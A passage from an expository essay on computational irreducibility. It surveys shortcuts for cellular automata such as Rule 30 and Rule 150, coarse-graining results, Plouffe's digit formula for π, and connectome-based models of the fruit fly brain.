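Other rows take a few jumps. Row 1,000 takes six, because 1,000 = 512 + 256 + 128 + 64 + 32 + 8. Each jump doubles the number of starting cells involved, so the answer takes 63 operations on 64 cells, while direct simulation needs 500,500 updates.

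### Other rules with shortcuts

Rule 90 combines a cell's two neighbours in the same way, and Rule 150 combines all three cells. *Diagonal Bases and Diagonal Periods of Elementary Cellular Automata* (2026) gives the algebra that covers all these rules. If a row is written as a polynomial, each step multiplies it by a fixed polynomial, which for Rule 150 is 1 + z + z². Squaring this gives 1 + 2z + 3z² + 2z³ + z⁴. Only whether each coefficient is odd or even matters, so this reduces to 1 + z² + z⁴, the original polynomial with its terms spread twice as far apart. After 2ⁿ steps of Rule 150, a cell is therefore the exclusive-or of the starting cell directly above it and the starting cells 2ⁿ places to the left and right of that one.

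Wolfram's *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes* (2019) gives an even simpler formula for the column next to the centre in the pattern that Rule 150 grows from one black cell. Counting the starting row as the first, the nth cell in that column is black exactly when n in binary ends in an odd number of zeros. One million in binary ends in six zeros, so the millionth cell is white.

Mathematicians call these rules additive, because the pattern from any starting row is an overlay of the patterns from its individual black cells. Rowland (2006) reports in *Local Nested Structure in Rule 30* that finding one cell in row t of Rule 90 takes O(log t) operations when the pattern starts from one black cell and O(t log t) when it starts from an arbitrary row, compared with O(t²) for simulation. Rowland notes that people easily see the structure behind the first shortcut but usually miss the structure behind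 the second.

A shortcut can also be hidden in arithmetic. Wolfram's example is the powers of 3 written in base 6, one per row: 1, 3, 13, 43, 213 and so on. Each new digit depends only on the digit above it and that digit's right-hand neighbour. The new digit is half the neighbour, rounded down, plus 3 if the digit above is odd. This is a cellular automaton with six colours, and its pattern looks complicated. But row n is 3ⁿ, which repeated squaring can compute in about log n multiplications. Someone who saw only the table of colours might never realise that the rule multiplies by 3.

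All these shortcuts use special properties of a rule. Hashlife, which Bill Gosper published in 1984, instead uses repetition in the pattern. Gosper designed it for the Game of Life, John Conway's two-dimensional cellular automaton. In the Game of Life, influence travels at most one cell per step, so an 8-by-8 block determines its central 4-by-4 block two steps later. As Sunehag (2026) explains in *From Grind to Grasp*, Hashlife stores blocks with their future centres and looks up the answer whenever a block recurs. It builds the results for larger blocks from those for smaller ones. A 16-by-16 block gives its centre four steps ahead, and each further doubling of the block's width doubles the number of steps.

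Hashlife can reduce the computation enormously for highly repetitive patterns. The Game of Life is a universal computer, so Hashlife also shows that a universal system can have huge shortcuts from many starting states. Natal and Al-saadi (2024) note in *Fast Simulation of Cellular Automata by Self-Composition* that Hashlife does poorly on chaotic patterns because few blocks recur. Similarly, Wolfram expects storing results to help little with Rule 30, because all blocks seem to occur about equally often in its rows.

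### The Rule 30 prizes

Rule 30 differs by only one term from Rule 150, which has a shortcut. If p, q and r are the colours of the left, centre and right cells, Rule 150 gives p + q + r and Rule 30 gives p + q + r + qr. In both rules, the new colour depends only on whether the sum is odd or even. The extra term qr prevents the cancellation that gives Rule 150 its shortcut. When Wolfram repeatedly composed Rule 30 with itself, the formulas kept getting more complicated.

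In October 2019 Wolfram offered $10,000 for the answer to each of three questions about the centre column of the pattern that Rule 30 produces from one black cell.

1. Does the column always remain non-periodic, or does it eventually start repeating?
2. Do black and white cells occur equally often in the long run?
3. Does finding the nth cell take at least O(n) computational effort?

In October 2026 an amateur research project, Wolfram · Collatz · Mahler's *Rule 30*, listed all three as open.

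Only the third question is directly about shortcuts, but a periodic column would answer it too. Once the column started repeating, the remainder of n divided by the period would be enough to find the nth cell. A sequence that never repeats can still be easy to predict. In the Thue–Morse sequence, for example, the nth term is 1 if n has an odd number of 1s in binary and 0 otherwise. The sequence never becomes periodic, but finding its billionth term only requires counting the 1s in a 30-digit binary number.

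### Whether the centre column ever repeats

The column shows no sign of becoming periodic in its first billion cells, but it could still become periodic later. Wolfram found a four-colour automaton whose centre column looks random for about 250 steps and then keeps one colour for at least a million more.

Erica Jen proved in 1986 that no two columns of Rule 30 can both become periodic. The proof runs the rule sideways. Rule 30 says that

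new cell = left ⊕ (centre or right),

where "centre or right" is 1 if at least one of the two is black. Rearranging this gives

left = new cell ⊕ (centre or right).

Two neighbouring columns therefore determine the column to their left, and so on leftwards. If two neighbouring columns both repeat every p rows from row T onwards, every column further left must do the same. But the column n places to the left of the centre is white until the pattern reaches it in row n, when it turns black. If n is at least T + p, that column is white for a full period from row T, so it would have to stay white forever. Since it turns black in row n, the two columns can't both be periodic.

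The result extends to columns that are further apart. Only finitely many cells lie between two given columns, so if both columns repeated, the cells between them would eventually repeat too. That would give two neighbouring repeating columns, which the first argument rules out. The proof does not rule out a single repeating column, which could be the centre one.

In September 2026, Condrey's *Finite Configurations Cannot Generate a Constant Trace in Rule 30* ruled out the simplest kind of repetition. If a starting row has finitely many black cells, and at least one, no column can settle permanently on one colour. Jen's earlier work had already excluded a column that stays black. If the centre stayed white forever, the cells on its right would force a pattern on its left with a black cell at every odd distance beyond some point, which would require infinitely many black cells. Condrey also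 found how long the centre can keep one colour. If all the black cells in the starting row lie within ten places of the centre, for example, it can do so for at most 12 rows, including the first. No one has yet ruled out columns that alternate between black and white or repeat with a longer period.

### Whether black and white are equally common

Wolfram's counts for the centre column are very close to even. For comparison, the last column of the table gives √N, which is about the typical gap between heads and tails in N tosses of a fair coin.

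| Cells | Black | White | Gap | Typical gap for a coin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 481 | 519 | 38 | 32 |
| 1,000,000 | 500,768 | 499,232 | 1,536 | 1,000 |
| 100,000,000 | 50,009,976 | 49,990,024 | 19,952 | 10,000 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 500,025,038 | 499,974,962 | 50,076 | 31,623 |

A fair coin would produce a gap at least as large as the last one about one time in nine. Longer blocks also look random, and all 4,194,304 possible blocks of 22 cells appear within the first 59 million steps.

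Trends like this can fail very late. A formula called the logarithmic integral estimates how many prime numbers lie below n, and its estimate is too high for every large n that anyone has checked. But mathematicians have proved that it is too low for some n below 10³¹⁷.

Equal frequencies can be proved when the starting row is random. *Symmetric Nonlinear Cellular Automata as Algebraic References for Rule 30* (2026) gives a proof, but it wrongly assumes that a fair random bit combined with any other bit by ⊕ is still fair, even if the two are related. (A bit combined with itself always gives 0.) The result is still correct, because in a row of independent coin tosses the left cell is independent of the other two, so the new cell is fair. Every block in the new row also has exactly four possible predecessors, so all blocks of the same length remain equally likely and the argument can be repeated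 for the next row. The proof does not apply to the prize question, which starts from a single black cell rather than a random row.

### Whether the nth cell has a shortcut

Simulating n rows of Rule 30 takes about n² cell updates. The third prize question is whether finding the nth cell takes at least O(n) steps, a much lower threshold that Wolfram calls "somewhat arbitrary". A method that took n^1.5 steps would find the millionth cell in about a billion steps instead of a trillion. Most people would call that a substantial shortcut, but the answer to the prize question could still be yes, so a yes would not prove that Rule 30 is computationally irreducible. In 2019 Wolfram knew of no method in which the number of steps grew as any power of n below 2.

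Parts of the pattern do have shortcuts. Rowland proved that the diagonals alongside the right edge are all periodic, with periods that are powers of 2. The eighth diagonal, counting the edge itself as the first, repeats every 32 rows. One billion is a multiple of 32, so the eighth cell from the right edge of row one billion has the same colour as the corresponding cell in row 0, which is white. *Diagonal Periods and Newton Supports of Rules 30, 86 and 135* (Nersissian, 2026) gives a formula for the whole eighth diagonal that needs only three tests on the binary digits of the row number.

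The centre column crosses a new diagonal in every row, and the diagonals' periods grow quickly. The 54th repeats only after 4,194,304 rows. The formulas also get longer. Before any compression, the formula for the 20th diagonal has 105 terms and the one for the 44th has 64,939. Nersissian stresses that the work of finding a formula is separate from the work of evaluating it. But long formulas don't prove that the centre column is hard to compute, because a completely different method might not need them.

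Rowland also suggested a way to detect shortcuts that the eye might miss. The method compares row 2ⁿ with the starting row and counts the matching cells inwards from the right edge until the two rows differ. In Rule 90 the match length doubles each time n increases by one. In Rule 30 the lengths begin 1, 3, 4, 6, 7, 9, 15 and reach only 93 cells at row 2⁴⁰, or about a trillion. Rowland conjectures that, for rules of this type, the automaton is irreducible exactly when the sequence of lengths is irreducible. The conjecture fits the examples Rowland checked, but the evidence is partly circular because Rowland judged irreducibility in many of them by looking at the pattern.

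Wolfram has also looked for regularities in the centre column with statistical tests, large families of other cellular automata and neural networks, and found none. For many years his software used Rule 30 to generate random numbers, and no user reported a genuine departure from randomness. These are reasons to doubt that the column has any simple statistical pattern. They are much weaker evidence against a mathematical shortcut, since the binary digits of π also look random although short programs produce them. The neural networks date from 2019, so their failure is little evidence of what current AI systems could find.

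### Skipping rows

Natal and Al-saadi found a faster way to simulate any one-dimensional cellular automaton, including Rule 30. They use a lookup table, like the ten-row table for Rule 30 in the previous section, to find a cell's colour k rows ahead from the 2k + 1 cells that affect it. But they increase k as n grows, which reduces the time from O(n²) to O(n²/log n).

A larger k skips more rows, but each extra row makes the table four times as large. Filling in one entry takes k² updates of the original rule, because the program simulates that small patch step by step. Natal and Al-saadi choose k so that running the automaton and building the table take about equally long. Ignoring constant factors, this means solving n²/k = k² × 2²ᵏ.

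For a million rows, this gives k ≈ 14, so about 71 billion table lookups replace a trillion cell updates. The table has 2²⁹ entries and occupies about 67 megabytes at one bit per entry. Building it takes another 105 billion updates, so the total saving is slightly less than sixfold. A smaller table, with k = 12, works better for a million rows. It occupies about 4 megabytes, and the total saving is about elevenfold. For a trillion rows, the same equation gives k ≈ 32, and the table would need more than four million terabytes.

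In practice the method is slower than ordinary code, which can pack many cells into one machine word and update them together. Natal and Al-saadi found that such code is several times faster for any reasonable number of rows. They estimate that a table skipping 27 rows at a time would occupy 4.5 petabytes and would overtake the ordinary program after about 60 years of running.

The method can reach a later row of Rule 30 without computing every row before it. With k = 14, the program skips 13 of every 14 rows. If irreducibility meant that a program had to compute every intermediate state, this would refute it for Rule 30.

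This result is weak evidence against irreducibility in the sense that prediction takes about as much computation as the process itself. Unlike a constant factor, the saving grows without limit, but so slowly that going from a million rows to a trillion only slightly more than doubles k. The saving also depends on how one counts steps. Natal and Al-saadi assume that a machine can look up an address about log n digits long in one step. A machine that can also update log n cells in one step would save the same factor without skipping any rows.

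### The digits of π

Wolfram compares the centre column with the digits of π, which also look random although a definite procedure generates them. A proof from the 1760s that π is irrational answers the first prize question for π, because it implies that the digits never start repeating. The second question is still open for π. Among the first 40 trillion binary digits, 1s and 0s are almost equally common, with a ratio of about 0.9999998, but nobody has proved that this ratio approaches 1.

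The third question has a surprising history. Until the 1990s, mathematicians assumed that finding the nth digit of π required computing all the earlier ones. In 1995 Simon Plouffe discovered a way around this, which uses the formula

π = Σ (1/16ᵏ) × [4/(8k + 1) − 2/(8k + 4) − 1/(8k + 5) − 1/(8k + 6)],

where k runs through 0, 1, 2 and so on. Multiplying π by 16ⁿ moves the point n places to the right in base 16, so the next digit is the first one after the point. Whole numbers don't affect that digit. In a term such as 16ⁿ⁻ᵏ/(8k + 1), one can therefore replace 16ⁿ⁻ᵏ by its remainder on division by 8k + 1, which repeated squaring finds quickly. The calculation uses only fairly small numbers and very little memory.

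Plouffe's method still takes at least O(n) effort, because the sum has about n terms that matter. Wolfram attributes this to the need for n-digit precision, but the method's main attraction is that it avoids such precision. Plouffe's discovery shows that computing a value in a sequence can take a lot of work even when the earlier values aren't needed. It also shows that people can assume for a long time that every earlier value is necessary just because nobody has found a way to skip them.

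### A survey of small machines

Rule 30 is a single program that Wolfram chose because it looked random. Learning how common shortcuts are requires testing many programs without choosing them for their appearance. Zenil, Soler-Toscano and Joosten (2011) did this in *Empirical Encounters with Computational Irreducibility and Unpredictability*.

Zenil and colleagues ran every Turing machine of a certain type with two symbols and two or three internal states. There are 4,096 such machines with two states and 2,985,984 with three. Each machine received the numbers 0 to 20 as inputs and had 1,000 steps to finish each one. Some machines finished for small inputs but ran out of steps for larger ones. They then gave the known results to a program that searches for a formula behind a list of whole numbers. From 3, 6, 9, 12, for example, it would predict 15. They used it to predict the missing outputs,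 as well as the number of steps and the amount of tape each machine would use, and checked the predictions by running the machines for longer.

Zenil and colleagues selected 1,684 three-state machines for this test. On the first attempt, the program made wrong predictions for 45 machines and missed results for another 108. After they adjusted it to focus on the later values in each list, it failed on only eight machines, or about 0.5%. These eight used the most time and tape, and one of them ran for 894,481,409 steps.

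In a larger test, the program failed on 69 of 30,955 four-state machines, a success rate of 99.78% (the paper gives ".78", apparently a slip). This sample favoured easy cases, because Zenil and colleagues kept only machines whose first results matched a function that a smaller machine had already computed.

The survey shows that shortcuts are very common among the smallest machines. It doesn't show that they are common among larger programs, because a machine with three states has little room for complicated behaviour. Wolfram's claim also exempts obviously simple processes, which probably include many of these machines.

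The eight failures are not good evidence of irreducibility either. Zenil and colleagues attribute them to outputs that grew too fast for the program to find a formula. One of the sequences begins 21, 43, 1367, 2735, 1398111, 2796223. Every second term that Zenil and colleagues print is twice the term before it, plus 1, so the sequence has at least some structure that the program didn't use.

The formula finder could also be wrong when it did give an answer. Given the first 16 running times of one four-state machine, ending in 14579 and 21867, it predicted 45925 for the next, but the machine took 43739 steps. A formula that fits all the known data is therefore only a candidate for a shortcut. For Rule 102, by contrast, the cancellation proves that the shortcut works for every starting row and every n. A process with a shortcut proven in this way is not irreducible, however complicated its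 behaviour looks.

A failed search proves less than a successful one. Running every machine with three states can show that none of them computes a given result faster, but a machine with four states still might. A billion cells of Rule 30 exclude a short period that begins early, but not one that begins after a trillion rows. Neither result rules out a shortcut that uses a method nobody has tried. The shortcut for the six-colour automaton was one of these until someone noticed that the rows are powers of 3.

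## Predicting the large-scale pattern without the detail

The shortcuts in the previous section give the exact colours of cells. People who forecast traffic or the weather seldom need that much detail, and may be able to predict what they need without computing the rest. The physicists Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld tested this idea on the 256 simplest cellular automata, first in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems* (2004) and more fully in *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems* (2006). They used coarse-graining, which replaces a detailed description with one that groups many states together and ignores the differences between them.

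### Running and projecting

The procedure has three steps.

1. Divide the row into blocks of N cells, called supercells. With two colours, a supercell has 2ᴺ possible states.
2. Choose a projection P that turns each supercell into one new cell. Some different supercells must give the same new cell, so that the projection loses information.
3. Look for a new rule B that acts on the new cells and takes one step for every N steps of the original rule A.

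The new rule is a valid coarse-graining if, for every starting row a,

P(Aᴺ(a)) = B(P(a)).

On the left, the original automaton runs for N steps and P then projects the result. On the right, P projects the starting row and the new automaton runs for one step. If the two sides always agree, they also agree after any number of steps t:

P(Aᴺᵗ(a)) = Bᵗ(P(a)).

A forecaster can therefore project the starting row once and ignore the detail after that. Each update of a new cell replaces N² updates of old cells, so N = 2 cuts the work to a quarter. This saving is only a constant factor, and a much larger one requires a new rule that has a shortcut of its own.

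Israeli and Goldenfeld illustrate the method with Rule 128, under which a cell is black only if it and both its neighbours were black in the row before. Take N = 2 and let P turn the supercell 11 into a black cell and 00, 01 and 10 into white cells. Three neighbouring supercells contain six old cells. After two steps, the third cell is black only if cells 1 to 5 were all black, and the fourth only if cells 2 to 6 were. The middle supercell is therefore 11 exactly when all six cells were black, that is, when all three supercells were 11, so the new cells also follow Rule 128.

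Most projections fail. For example, suppose P instead gives black whenever a supercell contains at least one black cell. The rows 11 11 11 and 01 01 01 then both project to three black cells. After two steps of Rule 128, the middle supercell is still 11 in the first row but 00 in the second, so no rule for the new cells can be right in both cases.

### Which rules have a coarse-graining

Israeli and Goldenfeld found at least one coarse-graining for 240 of the 256 rules, including rules from all four of Wolfram's classes. The 16 exceptions were Rules 30, 45, 106 and 154 and their versions with left and right swapped, black and white swapped, or both.

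For supercells of up to four cells, they tried every projection onto two colours except the two that make every new cell the same. There are 65,534 such projections for four cells and more than four billion for five. For larger supercells they used a different search. It starts by treating only two supercell states as the same, then merges any others that the equation requires to be the same. This loses as little information as possible, and the new rule usually has many colours.

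Their most striking example is Rule 146, whose patterns look random. Grouping its cells into supercells of N = 3, and counting a supercell as black only when it is 111, turns it into Rule 128. Switching a supercell among the other seven states can change the detailed pattern over an ever wider area, but it never creates or destroys a solid black supercell. Rule 128 can be predicted without computing the rows in between, because a cell in row t is black exactly when the 2t + 1 nearest cells in the starting row were all black.

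The forecast is not very informative for a random starting row, because it is soon white nearly everywhere, while Rule 146 goes on producing its random-looking pattern. If each starting cell is equally likely to be black or white, about one supercell in eight is solid black. After one step of the new rule, a cell is black only if nine adjacent cells in the original row were all black, which has a probability of one in 512. After two steps, it requires 15 black cells, and the probability falls to one in 32,768.

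Rule 184 gives a more useful result. It is a simple model of one-lane traffic, in which each black cell is a car that moves one place to the right if that place is empty. With N = 2, Israeli and Goldenfeld replaced each supercell by the number of cars in it (0, 1 or 2). In the resulting three-colour rule, regions of 0s are empty road, regions of 2s are jams and regions of 1s are mostly freely moving traffic. The edges of a jam are blurred, because a single car in a supercell may be moving or stuck behind a car in the next one. Larger supercells need more colours than there are possible numbers of cars, because the arrangement of the cars also affects what happens next. By their formula, a supercell of ten cells, which can hold from 0 to 10 cars, needs 21 colours.

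### Rule 110, Rule 30 and missing patterns

Rule 110 matters most here because it is a universal computer. One of Israeli and Goldenfeld's two methods of coarse-graining it merges only supercell states whose differences soon stop affecting how the automaton evolves. For supercells of 6 cells, this reduces 64 states to 63, and for supercells of 12 cells, it removes 1,131 of 4,096. The coarse-grained automaton is nearly as complicated as the original.

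The second way turns Rule 110 into Rule 0, which makes every cell white after one step. It uses N = 5 and a projection that gives black for 01010 and white for the other 31 supercells. Rule 110 can never produce 01010. It makes a cell white only if the cell and its neighbours were 111, 100 or 000, so consider the middle white cell of 01010:

- If its surroundings were 100 or 000, the black cell on its right must have had the surroundings 001. The cell after that had 010 or 011, which both give black, not white.
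- If its surroundings were 111, the black cell on its left must have had 011. The cell before that had 001 or 101, which again both give black.

The pattern 01010 can therefore occur only in the starting row. The coarse-graining correctly predicts this but nothing else, and Israeli and Goldenfeld themselves call the result trivial.

Missing patterns also explain most of the 240 successes. According to Wolfram Science's *Surjectivity and injectivity*, exactly 30 of the 256 rules can produce every possible row. Each of the other 226 has a finite pattern it can never produce. As with Rule 110, a projection that singles out this pattern turns the rule into Rule 0, so all 226 must have a coarse-graining at some supercell size.

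In 14 of the remaining 30 rules, including Rules 90, 102 and 150, the new colour is the exclusive-or of one or more of the three cells, sometimes with black and white reversed. The cancellation that gives these rules shortcuts also gives them coarse-grainings. For example, if P takes the exclusive-or of each pair of cells, the coarse-grained version of Rule 102 is Rule 102 itself. The other 16 are exactly the rules that Israeli and Goldenfeld could not coarse-grain. Missing patterns and exclusive-or alone would therefore give the total of 240, so that total is not evidence that most complicated rules have an informative large-scale description. That evidence has to come from individual results, such as the one for Rule 184.

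Rule 30 is one of the 16. It can produce every pattern, so no supercell size will turn it into Rule 0. It is not known whether Rule 30 has some other coarse-graining. Israeli and Goldenfeld suspected that they had failed to coarse-grain these 16 rules because they lacked computing power.

### Larger supercells

There are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible projections at N = 7 for each pair of rules, and testing them all at a thousand a second would take about 10²⁸ years. In *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata* (2020), Song and Grochow avoided this by choosing the colour for one supercell state at a time. When a partial projection violated the equation, their program skipped every projection that began the same way. It completed the search up to N = 7 on a laptop.

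Song and Grochow found 56 new coarse-grainings between two-colour rules, all at N = 5 or 6 and none at N = 7. In 32 of these, the resulting rule is Rule 0 or its black counterpart, Rule 255. Another 12 lead to Rule 204, under which nothing ever changes. In the remaining 12, the colours flip at every step, the pattern slides sideways, or one colour steadily takes over. The resulting rules are therefore all easy to predict, but none of them does anything complicated.

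The original 16 rules, including Rule 30, and four others still had no coarse-graining by N = 7. Those four are not among the 30 rules that can produce every row, so each must have at least a trivial coarse-graining at some larger N.

Israeli and Goldenfeld argue that almost every cellular automaton has a coarse-graining if the supercells are large enough. The table for a two-colour rule contains eight bits. The supercell table, which gives a supercell's new state for every combination of three supercells, contains 128 bits at N = 2 and 16,384 at N = 4, but a short program can generate it by running the original rule. The table therefore contains less information relative to its length as N grows. Such a regular table is much more likely than a random one to satisfy the equation. At N = 2, about a third of the 256 rules have a valid projection onto two colours, compared with about one in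 16 million randomly chosen four-colour rules.

They could not prove the link between regular tables and coarse-graining, so they tested it experimentally. In samples of 10,000 rules, the share with at least one missing pattern approached 100% as the supercells grew. They also generated random rules with more or less regular tables and, to exclude the missing-pattern cases, searched for projections that send half the states to each colour. The search again succeeded far more often for rules with regular tables. *A Novel Algorithm for Coarse-Graining of Cellular Automata* (Magiera and Dzwinel, 2014) describes a different fast search, which also showed that the proportion of the 256 rules with a coarse-graining rises strongly with supercell size.

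These results support the claim that coarse-grainings are common, but the first experiment counts only reductions to Rule 0. Israeli and Goldenfeld go further and conclude that an update rule contains too little information to be complex at large scales. This doesn't follow, because the consequences of a short description can take a very long time to work out, which is why irreducibility is interesting. Rule 110's table has only eight bits, yet in Cook's construction widely spaced groups of gliders can carry out any computation.

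### How much a coarse-graining keeps

*Investigating Emergence by Coarse Graining Elementary Cellular Automata* (Weeks, Polack and Stepney, 2008) proposed telling informative coarse-grainings from empty ones by measuring the mutual information between the original automaton and the new one. Mutual information is the number of bits that the state of one reveals about the state of the other. In an exact coarse-graining, it equals the total information in the new automaton. Rule 0 always has the same state after one step, so its mutual information with Rule 110 is zero.

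They also allowed coarse-grainings that are sometimes wrong, and these can be more informative than exact ones. They coarse-grained Rule 162 in two ways with N = 2 and measured blocks of six old cells, which contained about 4.3 bits of information on average:

| New rule | Always correct? | Bits shared after 4 new steps | Bits shared after 10 new steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 128 | Yes | 0.276 | 0.093 |
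| Rule 170 | No | 1.879 | 1.825 |

Rule 128's predictions are never wrong, but a forecaster would learn almost nothing from them because they track black regions that soon die out. Rule 170 is sometimes wrong, but it captures the diagonal stripes that persist in Rule 162 simply by moving the whole pattern one place to the left at each step.

Weeks and colleagues therefore conclude that finding a valid coarse-graining is much easier than finding a good one. But their measure counts all bits equally, while people care about some far more than others.

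### The reply from physics

Sornette and Osorio argue in *Prediction* (2010), a chapter for a book on epilepsy, that irreducibility need not prevent prediction. Their example is the gas law pV = nRT, which holds however chaotically the molecules move. They cite Israeli and Goldenfeld as having shown that even Rule 110 becomes "relatively simple and predictable" when the fine detail is similarly ignored.

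The gas law is a good example of useful coarse-graining, but the comparison with Rule 110 is misleading. The gas law also discards nearly all the information about the molecules, so it would score badly if judged by the share of bits it keeps. It is useful because pressure and temperature vary and determine whether a tyre is safe or a boiler will burst. The coarse-graining of Rule 110 keeps a quantity that never changes after the start, and nobody has shown that Rule 110 has any quantity comparable to pressure.

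The gas law also doesn't satisfy Israeli and Goldenfeld's equation, which has to hold exactly for every starting state. Two gases with the same pressure and temperature can differ in ways that eventually affect those quantities, but the effects are usually far too small to notice. A cubic millimetre of air contains about 2.5 × 10¹⁶ molecules, and random variation changes its density by less than one part in 100 million. These averages work because the molecules move almost independently. They would work badly for a computer's memory, where changing one bit can change everything the computer does next.

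According to *Cellular Automata* (2026), physicists usually look for a large-scale rule that holds approximately, and may include chance, rather than an exact one. They check whether it reproduces densities and the correlations between distant places. For traffic or fluids, the result is often an equation in which the density at each point changes with the flow in and out, and the flow depends on the density. Such an equation can forecast how a traffic jam will move, whereas pV = nRT relates quantities at a single moment.

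A rule for groups of cells can involve chance even if the rule for individual cells does not. Costa and de Melo (2019), in *Coarse Graining of Partitioned Cellular Automata*, studied automata in which particles move without being created or destroyed. Detailed states that looked the same after the cells were grouped often had different futures, so the best rule for the groups could give only probabilities. Costa and de Melo found it hard to keep the grouped rule deterministic.

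### Thoughts as a coarse-graining of neural activity

For thoughts or intentions to be a coarse-graining of neural activity in Israeli and Goldenfeld's exact sense, there would have to be a fixed projection P from detailed brain states to thoughts. Write F(x, s) for the brain state that follows state x when the senses deliver the input s. The requirement is then that, for any two brain states x and y and any input s,

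if P(x) = P(y), then P(F(x, s)) = P(F(y, s)).

In words, two brains that have the same thought and receive the same input must have the same next thought, however much their neurons differ. If chance plays a part, they must have the same probability of each possible next thought.

*Software in the natural world* (Rosas, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) calls a large-scale level informationally closed if knowing the full detail never improves on the best probabilistic forecast of the level's future made from its large-scale past alone. The paper's model for such a level is software. When a computer runs the command c = a + b, the value of c depends on a and b but not on the spins of the electrons in its transistors.

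Engineers design computers to work this way, but nobody designed the brain. Rosas and colleagues give an evolutionary reason to expect something similar in living things, since an organism has to control itself through quantities it can influence, and it can't steer single molecules. This makes closed levels in the brain plausible, but it doesn't show that those levels correspond to what people call thoughts and intentions.

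Everyday thoughts, described in a few words, almost certainly fail the test. Suppose two people both intend to walk to a café, but one has a dormant memory of leaving the stove on. Their present thoughts are the same, but a minute later one of them turns back. To restore closure, P has to include that memory, along with every other memory, mood and habit that might affect a later thought. The description could be nearly as detailed as the brain, much as Rule 110 keeps 63 of its 64 states at N = 6. The projection would also have to combine activity from distant parts of the brain, whereas Israeli and Goldenfeld only grouped neighbouring cells.

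Even if thoughts form a closed level, they might not be easy to predict. They could follow rules that allow no shortcut, just as a program can be hard to predict even for someone who knows every line of it. A forecaster would still save a lot of work by simulating the thoughts instead of the neurons.

An approximate coarse-graining might be enough for short forecasts. If neural detail changed the next thought only one time in a hundred, a forecaster who ignored that detail would predict the next thought correctly 99% of the time. But the chance of predicting 100 thoughts in a row correctly would be about 37%.

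## Models of nervous systems and how far ahead they predict

Neuroscientists have two main ways to predict what neurons will do. They can model every neuron and simulate the whole system step by step, or they can fit a surrogate model, which reproduces the system's outputs without following its internal steps. A surrogate that matched a full simulation with a tiny fraction of the computation could be a shortcut for that system, at least over the range where it worked.

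In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) reserve "emulation" for models that reproduce a brain's outputs through the same internal causes, and use "simulation" for models that need only match the outputs. Their example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary. It might imitate the writer well, but if asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, it would probably make one up. Surrogate models in general can fail on inputs unlike their training data.

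### A fly brain, neuron by neuron

A connectome is a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the connections between them. To make one, researchers slice a preserved brain very thinly, photograph the slices with an electron microscope and trace each neuron from slice to slice. *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu, Sterne and colleagues, 2024) describes a working model built from a connectome of the adult fruit fly's brain, with 127,400 neurons and about 50 million connections.

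Every neuron in the model follows the same two equations, with time in milliseconds and voltage in millivolts:

```
dv/dt = (g − (v + 52)) / 20
dg/dt = −g / 5
```

The voltage v drifts back to its resting value of −52 unless the input g pushes it away, and g fades within a few milliseconds. When v reaches −45, the neuron fires a spike and v returns to −52. After 1.8 milliseconds, the spike raises g in each receiving neuron by 0.275 per synapse if the sender is excitatory, or lowers it by the same amount if the sender is inhibitory. With these values, a single spike can make a resting neuron fire only if it arrives through about 160 or more synapses, so most neurons fire only when several inputs arrive close together.

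The model leaves out the shapes of neurons, differences between receptors, direct electrical connections, neurons that signal without spiking, and internal states such as hunger. It also leaves out neuropeptides, signalling molecules that can act over long distances. In the model, every neuron is silent until something stimulates it. Shiu and colleagues adjusted only one number, the 0.275, and took the rest from earlier measurements and from the wiring.

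Shiu and colleagues tested the model mainly on feeding. A hungry fly that tastes sugar extends its proboscis, and a motor neuron called MN9 lifts the largest part of it. When they strongly stimulated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, MN9 fired in every run. When they randomly shuffled the connection strengths before stimulating those neurons, MN9 fired in only one run out of 100, so the result depends on the fly's actual wiring. The model also predicted that a group of taste neurons thought to attract flies to salt would instead inhibit feeding. When they switched these neurons on with light in living flies, the flies did extend the proboscis less often in response to weak sugar.

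In a larger test, the researchers activated 106 types of neuron one at a time, in the model and in living flies. The model predicted that 11 types would make the fly extend its proboscis, and 10 did. Of the 95 types it predicted would have no effect, four also made the fly extend its proboscis.

Across all of Shiu and colleagues' experiments, 91% of the model's 164 predictions were correct. This figure somewhat overstates how well the model predicts, because most types of neuron in the larger test have no effect on the proboscis. Guessing "no effect" every time would have been correct for 92 of the 106 types, while the model was correct for 101. Shiu and colleagues put the accuracy at 84% without that test.

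Several of the model's errors follow from its simplifications. For example, a type of neuron called Phantom makes living flies extend the proboscis, but the model predicted no effect. Phantom is probably inhibitory, and it connects to another inhibitory neuron that may normally suppress feeding. In the model, that second neuron is already silent, so inhibiting it changes nothing.

These predictions cover which neurons respond to a stimulus and whether a movement follows, but not exact spikes. Shiu and colleagues don't expect even the firing rates to be accurate. The model also can't predict what a fly will do spontaneously, because its neurons never fire without a stimulus.

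The model's successes also don't show that simulating the whole brain is necessary. Even the strongest sugar stimulus made only 455 of the 127,400 neurons fire. A model neuron that never fires has no effect on the others, so a model of those 455, less than 1% of the total, would give exactly the same result for that stimulus. Shiu and colleagues had to run the whole model to identify those neurons, but they could then use the smaller model to repeat the simulation.

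### Flies and worms since 2024

In 2026 the company Eon Systems connected a model of the fruit fly's brain to a simulated body. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reports that the model has over 125,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. In ISPR's *Researchers upload model of fly's brain to Matrix* (2026), a co-founder says that sensory signals from the body enter the brain model, activity spreads through the connectome, and motor commands move the body, producing several behaviours.

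Lifelike movement is weak evidence that a brain model is right. In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) showed this by connecting a simulated fly body to a worm's nervous system, using the connectome of the 302-neuron *Caenorhabditis elegans*. Signals from 148 sensors in the fly's body reached the worm's sensory neurons through random connections. They put an artificial neural network between the worm's motor neurons and the fly's legs and trained it by trial and error to copy recordings of real flies walking.

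The hybrid walked very realistically, although worms have no legs and a fly has more motor neurons for its legs alone than a worm has neurons in total. Only the added network learned, and Brunton and colleagues expect that a randomly connected network would have worked as well as the worm's brain. They conclude that such models need realistic connections between brain and body, and predictions that experiments can check. Shiu and colleagues met the second requirement with their tests on living flies.

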